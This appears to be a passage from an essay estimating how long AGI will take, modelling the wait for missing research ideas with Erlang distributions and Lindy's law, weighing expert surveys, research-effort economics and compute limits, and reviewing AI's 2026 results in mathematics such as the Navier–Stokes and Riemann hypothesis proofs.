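Today may not be a random moment, either. People ask about the next paradigm most often when AI is booming, and AI booms soon after a big advance. If that is why we are asking now, the time since the last advance is probably a small part of the gap, and the formula is too optimistic. Alexander thinks the law overestimates the wait because the number of researchers has grown so fast, and calls it "a useful upper bound". But it can be an upper bound on the wait for AGI only if AGI needs a single idea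 and the next big idea is the right one. Another idea as big as the transformer might revolutionize robotics but leave continual learning unsolved.

### Waiting for several ideas in turn

Benson-Tilsen expects several ideas to be missing, and suggests in *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* that a model of the wait could start from "a mixture of Erlang distributions". An Erlang distribution describes the total wait for a number of events that happen one after another, when each has the same constant chance of happening in any given month once the one before it is done. If *k* ideas are missing, each takes *m* years on average, and *x* stands for *t*/*m*, then:

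probability of waiting longer than *t* years = e^(−*x*) × (1 + *x* + *x*²/2! + … + *x*^(*k*−1)/(*k*−1)!)

The terms in the brackets correspond to the ways the work could be unfinished after *t* years, with researchers having found none of the ideas, exactly one, and so on up to *k* − 1. If only one idea is needed, the brackets contain only the 1, and the probability is e^(−*t*/*m*).

Suppose AGI needs thirty years of work on average, either for one idea or for three that average ten years each. The table compares these cases with Lindy's law.

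| What is missing | 10% chance within | 25% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One idea averaging 30 years | 3 years | 9 | 21 | 69 |
| Three ideas in turn, averaging 10 years each | 11 years | 17 | 27 | 53 |
| One idea as big as the transformer (Lindy's law) | 1 year | 3 | 9 | 81 |
| One idea as big as deep learning (Lindy's law) | 2 years | 5 | 16 | 144 |

If the average total wait is fixed at thirty years, AGI is more likely to arrive early when it needs fewer ideas, because fewer searches have to go quickly. A single idea averaging thirty years has a 15% chance of being found within five years. If AGI instead needs three ideas averaging ten years each, each has a 39% chance of taking less than five years, but the chance of finding all three, one after another, within five years is only 1.4%. Very long waits also become rarer with more ideas, since a slow search for one is often partly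 offset by a quick search for another. So a sceptic who splits the same thirty years among more ideas should consider AGI much less likely in the next decade, but also less likely to take until the end of the century.

All this assumes that the ideas have to come in order. If researchers could look for all three at once, the median wait would fall from 27 years to 16. Benson-Tilsen thinks many of the ideas depend on earlier ones, but doesn't say how many. Anyone who lists missing ideas should therefore also say which ones depend on others.

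Benson-Tilsen's suggestion includes a "mixture" because nobody knows how many ideas are missing. For example, someone might think that one, three and five missing ideas are equally likely, at ten years each. Averaging the three cases gives a 24% chance of finding all the missing ideas within ten years, a median wait of 25 years and a 10% chance of waiting more than 63. Nearly nine-tenths of that 24% comes from the case in which only one idea is missing, so the chance of AGI within a decade at the human pace depends mostly on how likely it is that at most one idea is missing.

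The ten years per idea and the constant rate are both guesses. A constant rate means that a search is no closer to success after twenty years than on its first day, but in practice researchers can often tell whether they are getting closer.

The one-idea model gives Lindy's law if we don't know the average time per idea and allow for a wide range of possible values. With the same allowance, the chance of finding *k* ideas one after another within *t* years is (*t* ÷ (*a* + *t*))^*k*. For two ideas as big as the transformer, the wait for a 25% chance rises from 3 years to 9, and the median wait from 9 to 22. For three such ideas, the figures are 15 and 35 years. So Alexander's argument is a good reply to someone who thinks AGI needs one new paradigm, but a much weaker one to Benson-Tilsen.

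### The dates Benson-Tilsen and Byrnes give

In July 2023 Benson-Tilsen gave AGI a 3–10% chance of arriving in the next 10–15 years and another 40–45% in the 45 or so years after that, with a median of about 2075. Benson-Tilsen called these "butt-numbers" and admitted to having almost no idea how much more understanding building AGI requires. The 3–10% would have been lower without an allowance for the whole view being wrong. The estimate has a long tail after 2075 because civilisation might collapse, AGI might be extremely hard to make, or people might agree not to make it. Benson-Tilsen still held basically the same views in a comment from around the turn of 2024–25.

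In the Erlang model, two ideas averaging 31 years each would give the same median and a 4–9% chance of AGI in the first 10–15 years, which is close to Benson-Tilsen's range. A single idea with the same median would give 12–18%. So the estimate makes sense if at least two hard ideas have to come one after another, but someone who expects only one would need a specific reason to be as confident that AGI won't come soon.

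Byrnes wrote in *Foom & Doom 1* in June 2025 that the next paradigm was "probably 5 to 25 years" away, and left the range unchanged when adding to the post in July 2026. Byrnes did not calculate the range, but gives reasons for both ends. Five years could be enough because LLMs went from not existing in 2018 to GPT-4 in 2023, and deep learning itself was a backwater as recently as 2012. It could take 25 because important inventions sometimes come much later than they could have. Based on researchers' progress so far and their current pace, Byrnes doubts that anyone will succeed in under five years, but doesn't rule that out, or a wait of more than 25.

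A constant-rate search for one idea can't put more than 54% of the probability in a range as narrow as 5 to 25 years, whatever average wait we choose, because it always leaves a good chance of success almost immediately or only much later. Byrnes relies on an impression that nobody is visibly close yet, which the model leaves out. That impression is a legitimate reason to lower the chance of success in the next few years, but outsiders can't easily check it, and a secretive company could be further along than published work suggests.

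The number of missing ideas could by itself account for the decades between these two estimates. If we treat 15 years, the middle of Byrnes's range, as the median wait for one idea, then the median wait for three ideas, found one after another, is 58 years. That is close to Benson-Tilsen's median, which was 52 years away when the essay appeared.

### Surveys of experts

Individual estimates like these vary so much that people often turn to surveys. One large survey is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), conducted in April and May 2026 with a panel that includes AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and costs at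 most five times as much as a human worker. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, gave a median of 2047.

The 2050 date leaves out the 20% chance that there is no AGI this century. Multiplying the two answers gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 and a 40% chance by 2050, passing 50% only in the late 2050s. This calculation is only roughly valid because the answers are medians from separate questions.

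The best-known surveys of only AI researchers come from the research group AI Impacts, which has run them since 2016. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the group wrote to about 20,000 authors from six leading publication venues in 2023, and 2,778 replied. Their combined answers put a 50% chance on "high-level machine intelligence" by 2047. AI Impacts defines this as AI that can do every task, unaided, better and more cheaply than human workers, which is a higher bar than AGI, since "every task" seems to include physical work. The 50% date was 2060 in the 2022 survey, which had 738 respondents, and 2040–2050 among four groups of experts whom other researchers polled in 2012 and 2013. AI Impacts ran its survey again in 2024, but in October 2025 it still described the results as coming soon.

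The answers depend heavily on how the question is worded. In the 2023 survey, AI Impacts also asked when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, and the combined answers did not reach an even chance until 2116, 69 years later than for every task. The two dates should be close together, since machines that can do every task can presumably do every occupation. The answers also depend on the method of analysis. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability, and analysts must fit a curve to each person's three points and then combine the curves. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both steps require judgement.

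The estimate also depends on who answers. About 15% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted took the 2023 survey. AI Impacts compared them with those who didn't and found only small signs of bias. People who had studied in Asia were somewhat less likely to reply and expected high-level machine intelligence sooner, so correcting for this would make the estimated date earlier. A group chosen differently can give a very different answer. Half of the forecasters in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, 17 years before the researchers' date for the same milestone. Most had some experience in AI, usually five years or less, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such AI would lead to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction.

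Nobody has a record of predicting AGI correctly, as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes, but some nearer-term forecasts can now be checked. The same review describes a 2025 survey in which a quarter of the experts gave an 81% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, and another quarter gave only 30%. AI solved one in 2026. *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found a wider pattern of underestimation. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, and AI experts also underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, but a reader who took their "in six months" to mean 6 to 18 months would have been about right.

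If the wait is mostly for scaling and engineering, I think the survey dates should be somewhat earlier, because forecasters underestimated those kinds of progress.

 The misses are much weaker evidence about how long a new learning algorithm will take to find.

Survey medians also combine the answers of people who think LLMs will be enough with those of people who expect a search lasting decades, so they don't describe how long either group thinks the missing ideas will take. Respondents may also have allowed for a growing field and help from AI, so someone who reads 2050 as 24 years of remaining work and then divides by a speed-up may count AI's help twice.

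### From the idea to a working system

A new idea takes time to develop after it appears. The transformer appeared in 2017, but ChatGPT, the first commercially successful product based on it, came out in 2022. Alexander's calculation uses the year each idea appeared, so it predicts when the next idea will appear and doesn't include the time to develop it. With another five-year lag, the 25% point for an idea as big as the transformer moves from three years to eight.

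Alexander expects a shorter lag next time because most of those five years went into scaling up, which companies have now done. If somebody finds a new paradigm in 2030, any leading company willing to bet on it could quickly supply enough compute to train models the size of a human brain. The episode notes for 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* list an Epoch AI finding that the world's AI computing capacity doubles every seven months. At that rate, it would grow about 380-fold in five years. Byrnes adds that between 2018 and 2023 the field had to train a large pool of experts, for instance in running a computation on many chips at once, and those experts are now available.

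Byrnes goes much further and thinks data centres will hardly be necessary. In Byrnes's view, the new paradigm could reach human level with a thousandth of the compute that developers used to train LLMs in 2022. Getting from the first impressive results to superintelligence would then take 0–30 person-years of research and at most about two calendar years. Byrnes expects this mainly because he believes intelligence has a simple core.

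A reader replied in the comments that a simple core can still take years to develop. A 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern LLM, yet getting from that core to today's models took many years of research. Chess and Go programs also took many years to pass through the range of human ability. The reader expects early versions of a new paradigm to be very inefficient, perhaps needing a thousand times as much compute as a human brain uses in a lifetime of learning. Large data centres would be most useful at that stage, because companies could run the inefficient version without waiting for a better one. The history of LLMs, chess and Go supports the reader, while Byrnes's estimate rests on a theory of the brain that nobody has yet turned into a working system. A lag of a few years therefore seems more likely than one of a few months.

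However, data centres don't help a new paradigm until someone decides to use them for it. Byrnes expects a new paradigm to have trouble attracting attention and money until it does something LLMs cannot, and LLMs can already do a lot. A good idea could go unused for years while the computers that could show it works are used to train LLMs. On Alexander's list, 43 years separate the multi-layer perceptron from modern deep learning, although for much of that time computers were also far too slow.

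The same delay means the missing idea may already exist in some little-read paper. If so, only the delay remains, and it could last a year or two once a leading company takes the idea seriously, or much longer if its inventors have to make it competitive with LLMs on their own.

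## Allowing for a larger research effort

The field is growing very quickly, whereas an estimate of thirty years of remaining work assumes that it keeps its present size. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates that staff numbers at the leading AI companies doubled or tripled each year from 2023 to 2025, that the supply of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, and that the compute used for training has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

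Staff numbers are a rough measure of research effort, because they include people who sell and support products. The number of machine-learning papers has grown more slowly, doubling about every two years according to a 2022 study that 80,000 Hours cites.

### The inputs argument

The researcher Carl Shulman argued on the Dwarkesh Podcast in June 2023 that such growth makes AGI much more likely in any given year than it used to be. Nobody knows how much compute it takes to develop AGI, but we can set rough limits. The earliest AI researchers had about as much as a fruit fly's brain uses in a minute, which was almost certainly too little. The compute needed to repeat evolution by brute force would almost certainly be enough, since evolution produced people and gradient descent is far more efficient. Someone who knows nothing else should spread their expectations evenly over the orders of magnitude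 (factors of ten) in between.

The chance of success in a given year then depends on how much of that range the field covers that year. The compute used for AI systems has grown by more than 20 orders of magnitude since 1952. A little over half of those orders of magnitude came by 2010, and the rest took only 13 more years. Shulman expected the present scale-up to cover about half of the remaining range in the next ten years or so, and therefore put about half of the probability in that period.

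Suppose 15 orders of magnitude remain. If compute doubles every two years, as it did for most of the field's history, it grows by 0.15 orders of magnitude a year, which gives a 1% chance of reaching the necessary level in the first year. If compute grows 4.5-fold a year, the chance is 4.4%.

In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, Benson-Tilsen replies that the argument is valid only if all the necessary inputs are growing. Benson-Tilsen thinks the scarce input is original thought about intelligence, which has grown much less than compute. Many new researchers think alike, and many scale up, vary or apply existing methods. Extra people hardly help when one idea has to come before the next.

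Making brute-force evolution work would take conceptual progress, even though it might produce an AGI that nobody understands. Benson-Tilsen broadly agrees that such a search would work with enough compute, but expects the first attempts to produce "basically nothing". The simulated creatures probably wouldn't get far beyond what the programmers had built in, and a shortcut that saved compute might also cut off the paths that lead to intelligence.

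Patel, who was interviewing Shulman, raised a similar objection, that perhaps five or ten people at each company produce most of the algorithmic progress. Shulman accepted that some researchers contribute more than ten times as much as the average employee, but pointed out that machine learning is an experimental field, where people learn an enormous amount by trying things and engineers do much of the work. This is a good answer for scaling and engineering, but less convincing for an idea as big as gradient descent, because more experiments help only if somebody thinks of the right ones.

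### A model of idea production

Economists have a standard model of how progress responds to effort, which goes back to work by Charles Jones in 1995:

growth rate of *A* = *c* × *E*^λ × *A*^(−β)

Here *A* is the level a technology has reached, such as how much an AI system can do with a given amount of compute. *E* is research effort, including people and the compute for their experiments, and *c* is a constant. Doubling the effort doubles the rate of progress if λ is 1, but if λ is below 1 the rate less than doubles, because researchers duplicate each other's work. If β is above 0, ideas get harder to find as the technology advances, so the same effort produces slower growth.

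Suppose research effort rises tenfold overnight and stays there. (OpenAI's staff grew tenfold between 2021 and March 2025.) *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses a λ of 0.75 and a β of 2.4 for the economy as a whole. With those values, *A* immediately grows 10^0.75 = 5.6 times as fast. Its growth then slows as ideas get harder to find, and is back at its old rate by the time *A* has roughly doubled.

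The extra effort still has a lasting benefit, because a smaller field would have run into the same difficult ideas later. Whatever β is, the larger field advances 5.6 times as fast as the smaller one at every level of *A*, so it reaches any given level in 1/5.6 of the time. Thirty years of remaining work for the smaller field would take the larger one 5.3 years.

In practice effort grows gradually, and it may stop growing. The table shows how many calendar years thirty years of remaining work would take without AI's help for different values of λ.

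| λ | Effort rises tenfold at once | Effort doubles every two years | Effort doubles every two years for five years, then stays level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 years | 7 | 8 |
| 0.75 | 5 years | 8 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 9 years | 11 | 14 |
| 0.25 | 17 years | 15 | 20 |
| 0 | 30 years | 30 | 30 |

Shulman's view of AI research as mostly experiment and engineering suggests one of the upper rows of this table, and Benson-Tilsen's view of conceptual research suggests one of the lower ones.

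The model is too optimistic about very large increases in effort, because it implies that enough effort can make any amount of progress take as little time as we like. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of engineers trying to make a factory produce robots more cheaply. However many engineers join the team, the factory won't be twice as productive ten minutes later, because people have to find improvements, make them and test them, probably several times over. If six of the thirty years consist of steps like these, which nobody can divide up or hurry, a tenfold rise in effort with a λ of 0.75 shortens the wait to about ten years instead of five, and no increase in effort could bring it below six.

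Trammell thinks a lack of researchers has usually slowed technology more than the difficulty of dividing up their work. If so, Benson-Tilsen's point about sequence matters less for a field that grows a few times larger than for one that grows a thousandfold. The point about researchers who think alike still applies.

### Ideas getting harder to find

The exponent β affects how much work remains, but not how much a given increase in effort shortens the wait. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) provides the best-known evidence that β is above zero. It divides the growth rate of a technology by the number of researchers working on it, and finds that this ratio, research productivity, was falling in almost every case it examined. The number of transistors on a computer chip has doubled about every two years for decades, but keeping up that pace now takes more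 than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. In the US economy as a whole, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s and research productivity has fallen 41-fold. The country has to double its research effort every 13 years just to keep growing at the same rate.

How much harder ideas become to find varies by field. Assuming λ is 1, Bloom and colleagues estimated a β of 3.4 for the whole economy but only 0.2 for chips. Productivity in chip research fell quickly mainly because effort grew so fast, not because the ideas were unusually hard to find. Ideas can also become easier to find for a while. In cancer research, the years of life saved per published clinical trial rose between 1975 and the mid-1980s before falling sharply. A new AI paradigm might likewise begin with a period of easy discoveries.

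The figures for the whole economy include the gains from entirely new technologies, so they are evidence that new lines of research do not make up for falling productivity within existing ones.

Because past progress relied on a growing field, we can't estimate the remaining work just by extending the trend. Suppose AI's efficiency, *A*, triples each year while research effort grows, and that λ and β are both 1. A hundredfold improvement then takes a little over four years. If effort stopped growing today, *A* would rise by the same absolute amount each year instead of tripling, and the same improvement would take 90 years. If AGI requires that improvement, two people who agree on all of this could still describe it as four years away or as needing 90 years of research, depending on whether they assume effort keeps growing or count years of work at today's level.

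The same correction shortens the nine-year median wait that Lindy's law gives for an idea as big as the transformer, because the field was much smaller for most of the past nine years. If effort doubled every two years and λ is 0.5, those nine years contain only 4.6 years of research at the field's present size. Applying the law to research instead of time gives a median of 4.6 more years of research at that size, which would take about 3.4 calendar years if the growth continued. This supports Alexander's claim that the law overestimates the wait, provided that the additional researchers have some chance of finding such an idea. If λ is close to zero, the median is still nine years.

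### Estimates for AI software

Effort and technology usually grow together, so λ and β are hard to estimate separately, and researchers often report the ratio λ/β. When effort grows steadily, this ratio equals the growth rate of the technology divided by the growth rate of effort.

*Estimating Idea Production* (2024) found a ratio of about 0.83 for computer chess, the kind of software with the best data. Its 90% ranges for other fields were very wide, such as 0.82 to 2.42 for computer vision and 0.46 to 3.67 for the efficiency with which reinforcement learning uses data. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) measured effort by the number of published papers and got central estimates between about 1.2 and 1.9 for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. It also used a different method for OpenAI. Each year, the company's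 spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold and its staff about 2.3-fold, while the efficiency of language models roughly tripled, which gives a ratio just below 1. Cunningham and colleagues use a value of 1. So ideas in AI software seem to get harder to find, but far less steeply than in the economy as a whole.

The estimates of λ itself are less believable. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) average Ho and Whitfill's results for the three fields and get a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. A λ above 1 would mean that additional researchers make each other more productive, the opposite of duplicating work. It seems more likely that the number of papers leaves out another input that was growing, and compute is the obvious candidate. Chan and colleagues warn that compute grew so fast over the period studied that software research may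 get credit for gains that depended on compute.

Compute also limits what hiring can achieve. Ho and Whitfill guess that about two-thirds of AI research spending goes to compute. If progress depends on people and compute in the same proportions, ten times as many researchers with no additional compute would increase effort only 2.2-fold. Any estimate of effort used with the table should therefore count people and compute together.

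All these studies measure how efficiently software uses compute or data, or how strong a program is at a task such as chess. None measures how often people find ideas as big as the transformer, so we can't get λ for conceptual research from them. If one idea is missing and everyone looks for it independently, ten times as many people should find it in about a tenth of the time, which is a λ of 1. Shared assumptions and steps that have to come in order lower λ. For conceptual research, a λ between 0.25 and 0.5 seems a reasonable guess, though no good measurement supports it. With λ in that range, if effort doubles every two years for five years and then stays level, thirty years of conceptual work would take 14 to 20 calendar years at the human pace.

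### Whether money for LLMs helps other approaches

Even that may be too optimistic, because effort on new paradigms may grow more slowly than the field. Most of the new money goes to companies that build LLMs. They compete with everyone else for researchers and chips, and their success makes other approaches look like a poor career choice.

Researchers outside these companies may also be unable to show that a good idea works. For example, according to Chan and colleagues, the transformer brings large gains when developers train it with a lot of compute but relatively small ones when they use little. Someone who had compared it with its rivals using little compute might have seen no reason to continue. Ho and Whitfill note that the supply of researchers and compute probably grows more slowly in universities than in AI companies, and that universities produce a shrinking share of notable models.

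On the other hand, a small share of a huge budget is still a lot of money. Anthropic is spending on compute and infrastructure at a rate of close to $40 billion a year. A new company with 1% of that would have almost as much as Anthropic had in 2023. Investors who have seen LLMs succeed are also more willing to bet on alternatives. LeCun, for instance, left Meta at the end of 2025 to found a company that develops world models. Some of the money for LLMs also pays for work on the ideas that AGI may still need. 80,000 Hours points out that researchers are trying to make models learn from less data and keep updating their weights.

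Research on alternatives to LLMs has probably grown in absolute terms while shrinking as a share of the field. Outsiders can't check this well, because companies don't publish how they divide their experiments between safe improvements and unusual ideas. To estimate how long a new paradigm will take, it seems sensible to assume that work on alternatives grows more slowly than the number of papers, and certainly more slowly than spending on compute. For a new method that keeps the LLM at its core, the growth of the whole field is a better guide.

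### Limits to growth around 2030

80,000 Hours argues that neither compute nor the workforce can keep growing at current rates much beyond 2030. AI chips already use about half of the most advanced production capacity at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes all the leading ones. Once they use all of it, supply can grow only as fast as TSMC builds factories, which need machines that only ASML makes. From 2029, chip production might therefore grow by only 20% a year. If chips also improve by 30% a year, total compute would then grow by about 50% a year instead of tripling. Electricity is another constraint, since AI chips may use 4% of the US supply by 2028, and ten times as many would use 40%.

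The supply of talented researchers is also finite. 80,000 Hours expects the workforce to keep growing easily until the end of the decade, then more slowly in the early 2030s unless AI can replace researchers by then. If growth in both compute and the workforce slows dramatically, progress that used to take two years might take five to seven.

These limits could loosen if AI earned trillions of dollars a year, because companies could then pay far more for electricity and finance many more chip factories. Revenue from the leading AI models was running at about $100 billion a year in autumn 2026 and had been more than tripling each year. But factories and power plants take years to build, so some slowdown around 2030 seems likely even if companies have the money.

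80,000 Hours concludes that if AI able to contribute to AI research hasn't arrived by 2028–2032, the yearly chance of getting it will fall substantially. This follows from Shulman's argument that success depends on reaching new levels of compute. In the example with 15 orders of magnitude left, about 12 would remain at the end of 2030. If growth in compute then dropped from 4.5-fold to 1.5-fold a year, the yearly chance of AGI would fall from about 5% to 1.4%.

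This doesn't follow if the missing input is an idea. The chance of finding one depends on how many people are looking, and the field of 2032 would still be much larger than today's even if it had stopped growing. Slower growth would stop the yearly chance from rising but wouldn't lower it. The chance would fall only if investors lost patience and the field shrank, or if years of failure showed that the problem was harder than people had thought. Benson-Tilsen's 2023 estimate gives later years a slightly higher chance, as it works out at between 0.2% and 1% a year for the first 10–15 years and about 1% a year for the next 45.

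## What AI's record in mathematics shows about conceptual work

The estimates so far count only human researchers. AI could shorten the wait for AGI a great deal, and it has produced its most impressive research in mathematics. If that research required AI to invent abstractions, as Demski predicted, AI might also be able to find the ideas that AGI still lacks. If AI has proved famous theorems without inventing much, its record is weaker evidence about conceptual research, although it could still speed up the rest of AI research.

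### From school competitions to the Riemann hypothesis

Patel recalls that in 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2024 DeepMind's AlphaProof reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where school pupils have nine hours over two days to solve six problems. A later DeepMind model reached gold-medal standard in 2025. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich said on a panel in Quanta Magazine's *Live from ICM 2026* that by July 2026 he could get perfect scores from GPT-5.6 at the push of a button.

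AI then moved on to research problems. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the company ran an internal model on ten problems set by leading experts, some of which had been open for years before the experts solved them. In May an unreleased OpenAI model disproved the unit-distance conjecture, which many mathematicians had worked on. In August OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, with results on problems whose main question had seen no progress for at least a decade. According to the announcement quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, a customer would have paid roughly $2,000 for the tokens needed to find the ten solutions.

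In September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. On 6 October it posted 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude.

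Three days later Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, which had been an open problem since the late 1970s. The problem concerns the permanent, which is calculated from a square table of numbers in the same way as the determinant, but without the minus signs. There are quick ways to calculate a determinant, but the proofs show that the number of additions and multiplications needed for the permanent grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson describes both proofs in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026).

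### How AI reached the results

The unit-distance result is a counterexample to a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946. He conjectured that the largest possible number of pairs exactly one unit apart among *n* points on a plane grows barely faster than *n* itself. Most of the effort since then went into proving this, but the model constructed arrangements with more pairs than the conjecture allows. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman had once tried and failed to disprove it. Kontorovich was most interested in what happened a week later, when other mathematicians used the ideas in the construction to settle the sum-product problem, which is about how few different sums and products a set of numbers can have at once. The model had therefore found a technique that people could use on other problems, which would be unlikely if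 it had just been lucky in a blind search.

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The prize question asks whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can develop a singularity, where its speed grows without limit in a finite time. Most specialists had been looking for singularities with computer simulations, but Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa worked without computers. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, they built an infinite sequence of well-behaved solutions and combined them into a single solution with a singularity. Their fluid needed an external force, and combining the solutions made this force irregular, but the prize problem allows only a smooth force.

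AI found a way to keep the force smooth. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company set groups of agents (copies of a model that work independently and message each other) to work on all the open Millennium problems. For Navier–Stokes, it told some groups to prove that fluids stay smooth and others to prove that they don't. Nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them this solution, and shared each group's most useful insights with the others. A group of about 10,000 agents had the answer 88 hours after the start. If they all worked the whole time, they did about a hundred years of continuous work.

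People came up with the unusual strategy, and the agents ran an enormous search for the missing step. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story.

The most important of the October results was a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians have a good formula for estimating how many prime numbers are below a number *x*. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, the estimate is never off by much more than the square root of *x*. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis only limits the error to *x* raised to some fixed power below 1. The proof needed no new concepts, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), although number theorists had long expected that even this weaker result would require them. Alexander Dunn, whose techniques the proof uses, called the proof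 "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas".

Number theorists understood their problem far better than anyone understands intelligence, but they still overestimated how many new ideas it needed. We should therefore be more careful with claims that AGI needs new ideas.

The proof of the full Riemann hypothesis is harder to classify. Mathematicians have known for decades that a simpler version, with polynomials in place of whole numbers, is true. Sergei Stepanov's proof of that version constructs a function that is zero many times over at every point to be counted. A function of limited complexity can have only so many zeros, which limits the number of points. One checks the multiplicity of each zero by differentiating. Whole numbers can't be differentiated, so nobody knew how to adapt the argument to them.

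Alpöge writes that he had found two quite different ideas in a simplified setting, one of them new, and guided Claude to a case where the two might work together. The plan was to use theta lifts, an existing operation that turns one highly symmetric function into another, as a substitute for multiplicity. Claude proposed applying the operation about √*X* times in a row to handle a sum of length *X*, so that each application would substitute for one more unit of multiplicity. Alpöge describes this as one of tens of such moments and says that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

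He also credits OpenAI. He recognised an argument in one of its October papers as Stepanov's method without the multiplicity. His timeline starts on the day OpenAI published that paper and ends less than six weeks later.

Every part of this has a precedent in known mathematics, yet a chain of √*X* theta lifts that imitates multiplicity is at least a new construction and may turn out to be a new concept, though nobody can judge that properly yet. The original proof was about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, compiled all 175,187 files and had two separately written programs check the logic, without finding an error. On 25 November Luke Sernau, colleagues at Anthropic and Claude posted a version that proves the same theorems in about 76,000 lines. An explanation for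 human readers will take longer, as Rubinstein's 265-page draft reduces the central inequality to thirteen statements that it does not yet prove. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard, as quoted by McBurnett (2026) in *After the heroes*, said, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true".

### Success rates and selection

Companies announce the problems their models solve and rarely the ones they fail on. When OpenAI published its ten August results, Willison (2026) pointed out that the company didn't say how many other problems it had spent money on without success. At the panel in July, Kontorovich had described giving AI 1,000 problems and having it solve perhaps 1% of them. At that rate, trying 1,000 problems would be enough to produce ten results, the number OpenAI published.

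The October release is more informative because the number of attempts is known, so we can calculate a success rate. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, according to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026). The model made progress on 372, or about 9%. The share it fully solved is lower, since the 372 include partial progress, but further attempts would presumably have solved some of the rest.

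A 9% success rate on open research problems is very high, and no human mathematician could attempt 4,000 of them. AI's list of results does depend partly on how many problems it can try, though. Trying many problems works well in mathematics, where a failed attempt wastes little and a checker can discard it, but few parts of conceptual research have thousands of well-posed problems.

Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes one way around the selection problem. Epoch AI collected unsolved problems in advance and had mathematicians sort them by importance, so that later AI results have a fixed "denominator". The collection is still selective in another way, because it includes only problems whose answers a program can check. According to *FrontierMath*, the first set leans towards combinatorics and number theory, where such problems were easiest to find.

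The Riemann hypothesis is a better answer to the suspicion that AI solves only famous problems that happen to be easy for it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about AI risk, made this point in a comment quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026). For decades, people had named this problem in advance as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. A week before the announcement, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus still expected a solution around 2035, and as recently as July they had expected one in the 2040s, though Mowshowitz cautions that many of them don't update their forecasts often. So the problem wasn't an easy one chosen afterwards, but it had been stated exactly, and mathematicians had written about it for more than 160 years.

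### Proving theorems and founding fields

In *Mathematics is Much More than Proof*, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that proof is only one part of mathematics and not the most important. Mathematicians once spent something like half their working time on numerical calculation, until computers took it over. Software then took over much symbolic manipulation, such as solving equations, and AI is now automating proof. Ord thinks the remaining work is asking the right questions and opening new fields, and that there is "very little evidence" that AI can do either.

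Ord argues that the choice of question matters because there are far too many to try them all. There are more mathematical statements short enough to fit on one line of a journal than there are particles in the observable universe. A machine that could prove any true statement in a microsecond, but went through the statements blindly, would not reach the unit-distance problem before the stars burnt out. A good judge of questions would not help either, because there isn't time to judge them all. Mathematicians must somehow arrive at good questions while skipping nearly all the bad ones.

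Ord also measures questions in bits, the units of information. Adding a yes or a no to a question gives the theorem, so the question already contains all but one bit of it. This seems a poor measure of the work involved, because Riemann asked his question in 1859 and finding the last bit took 167 years.

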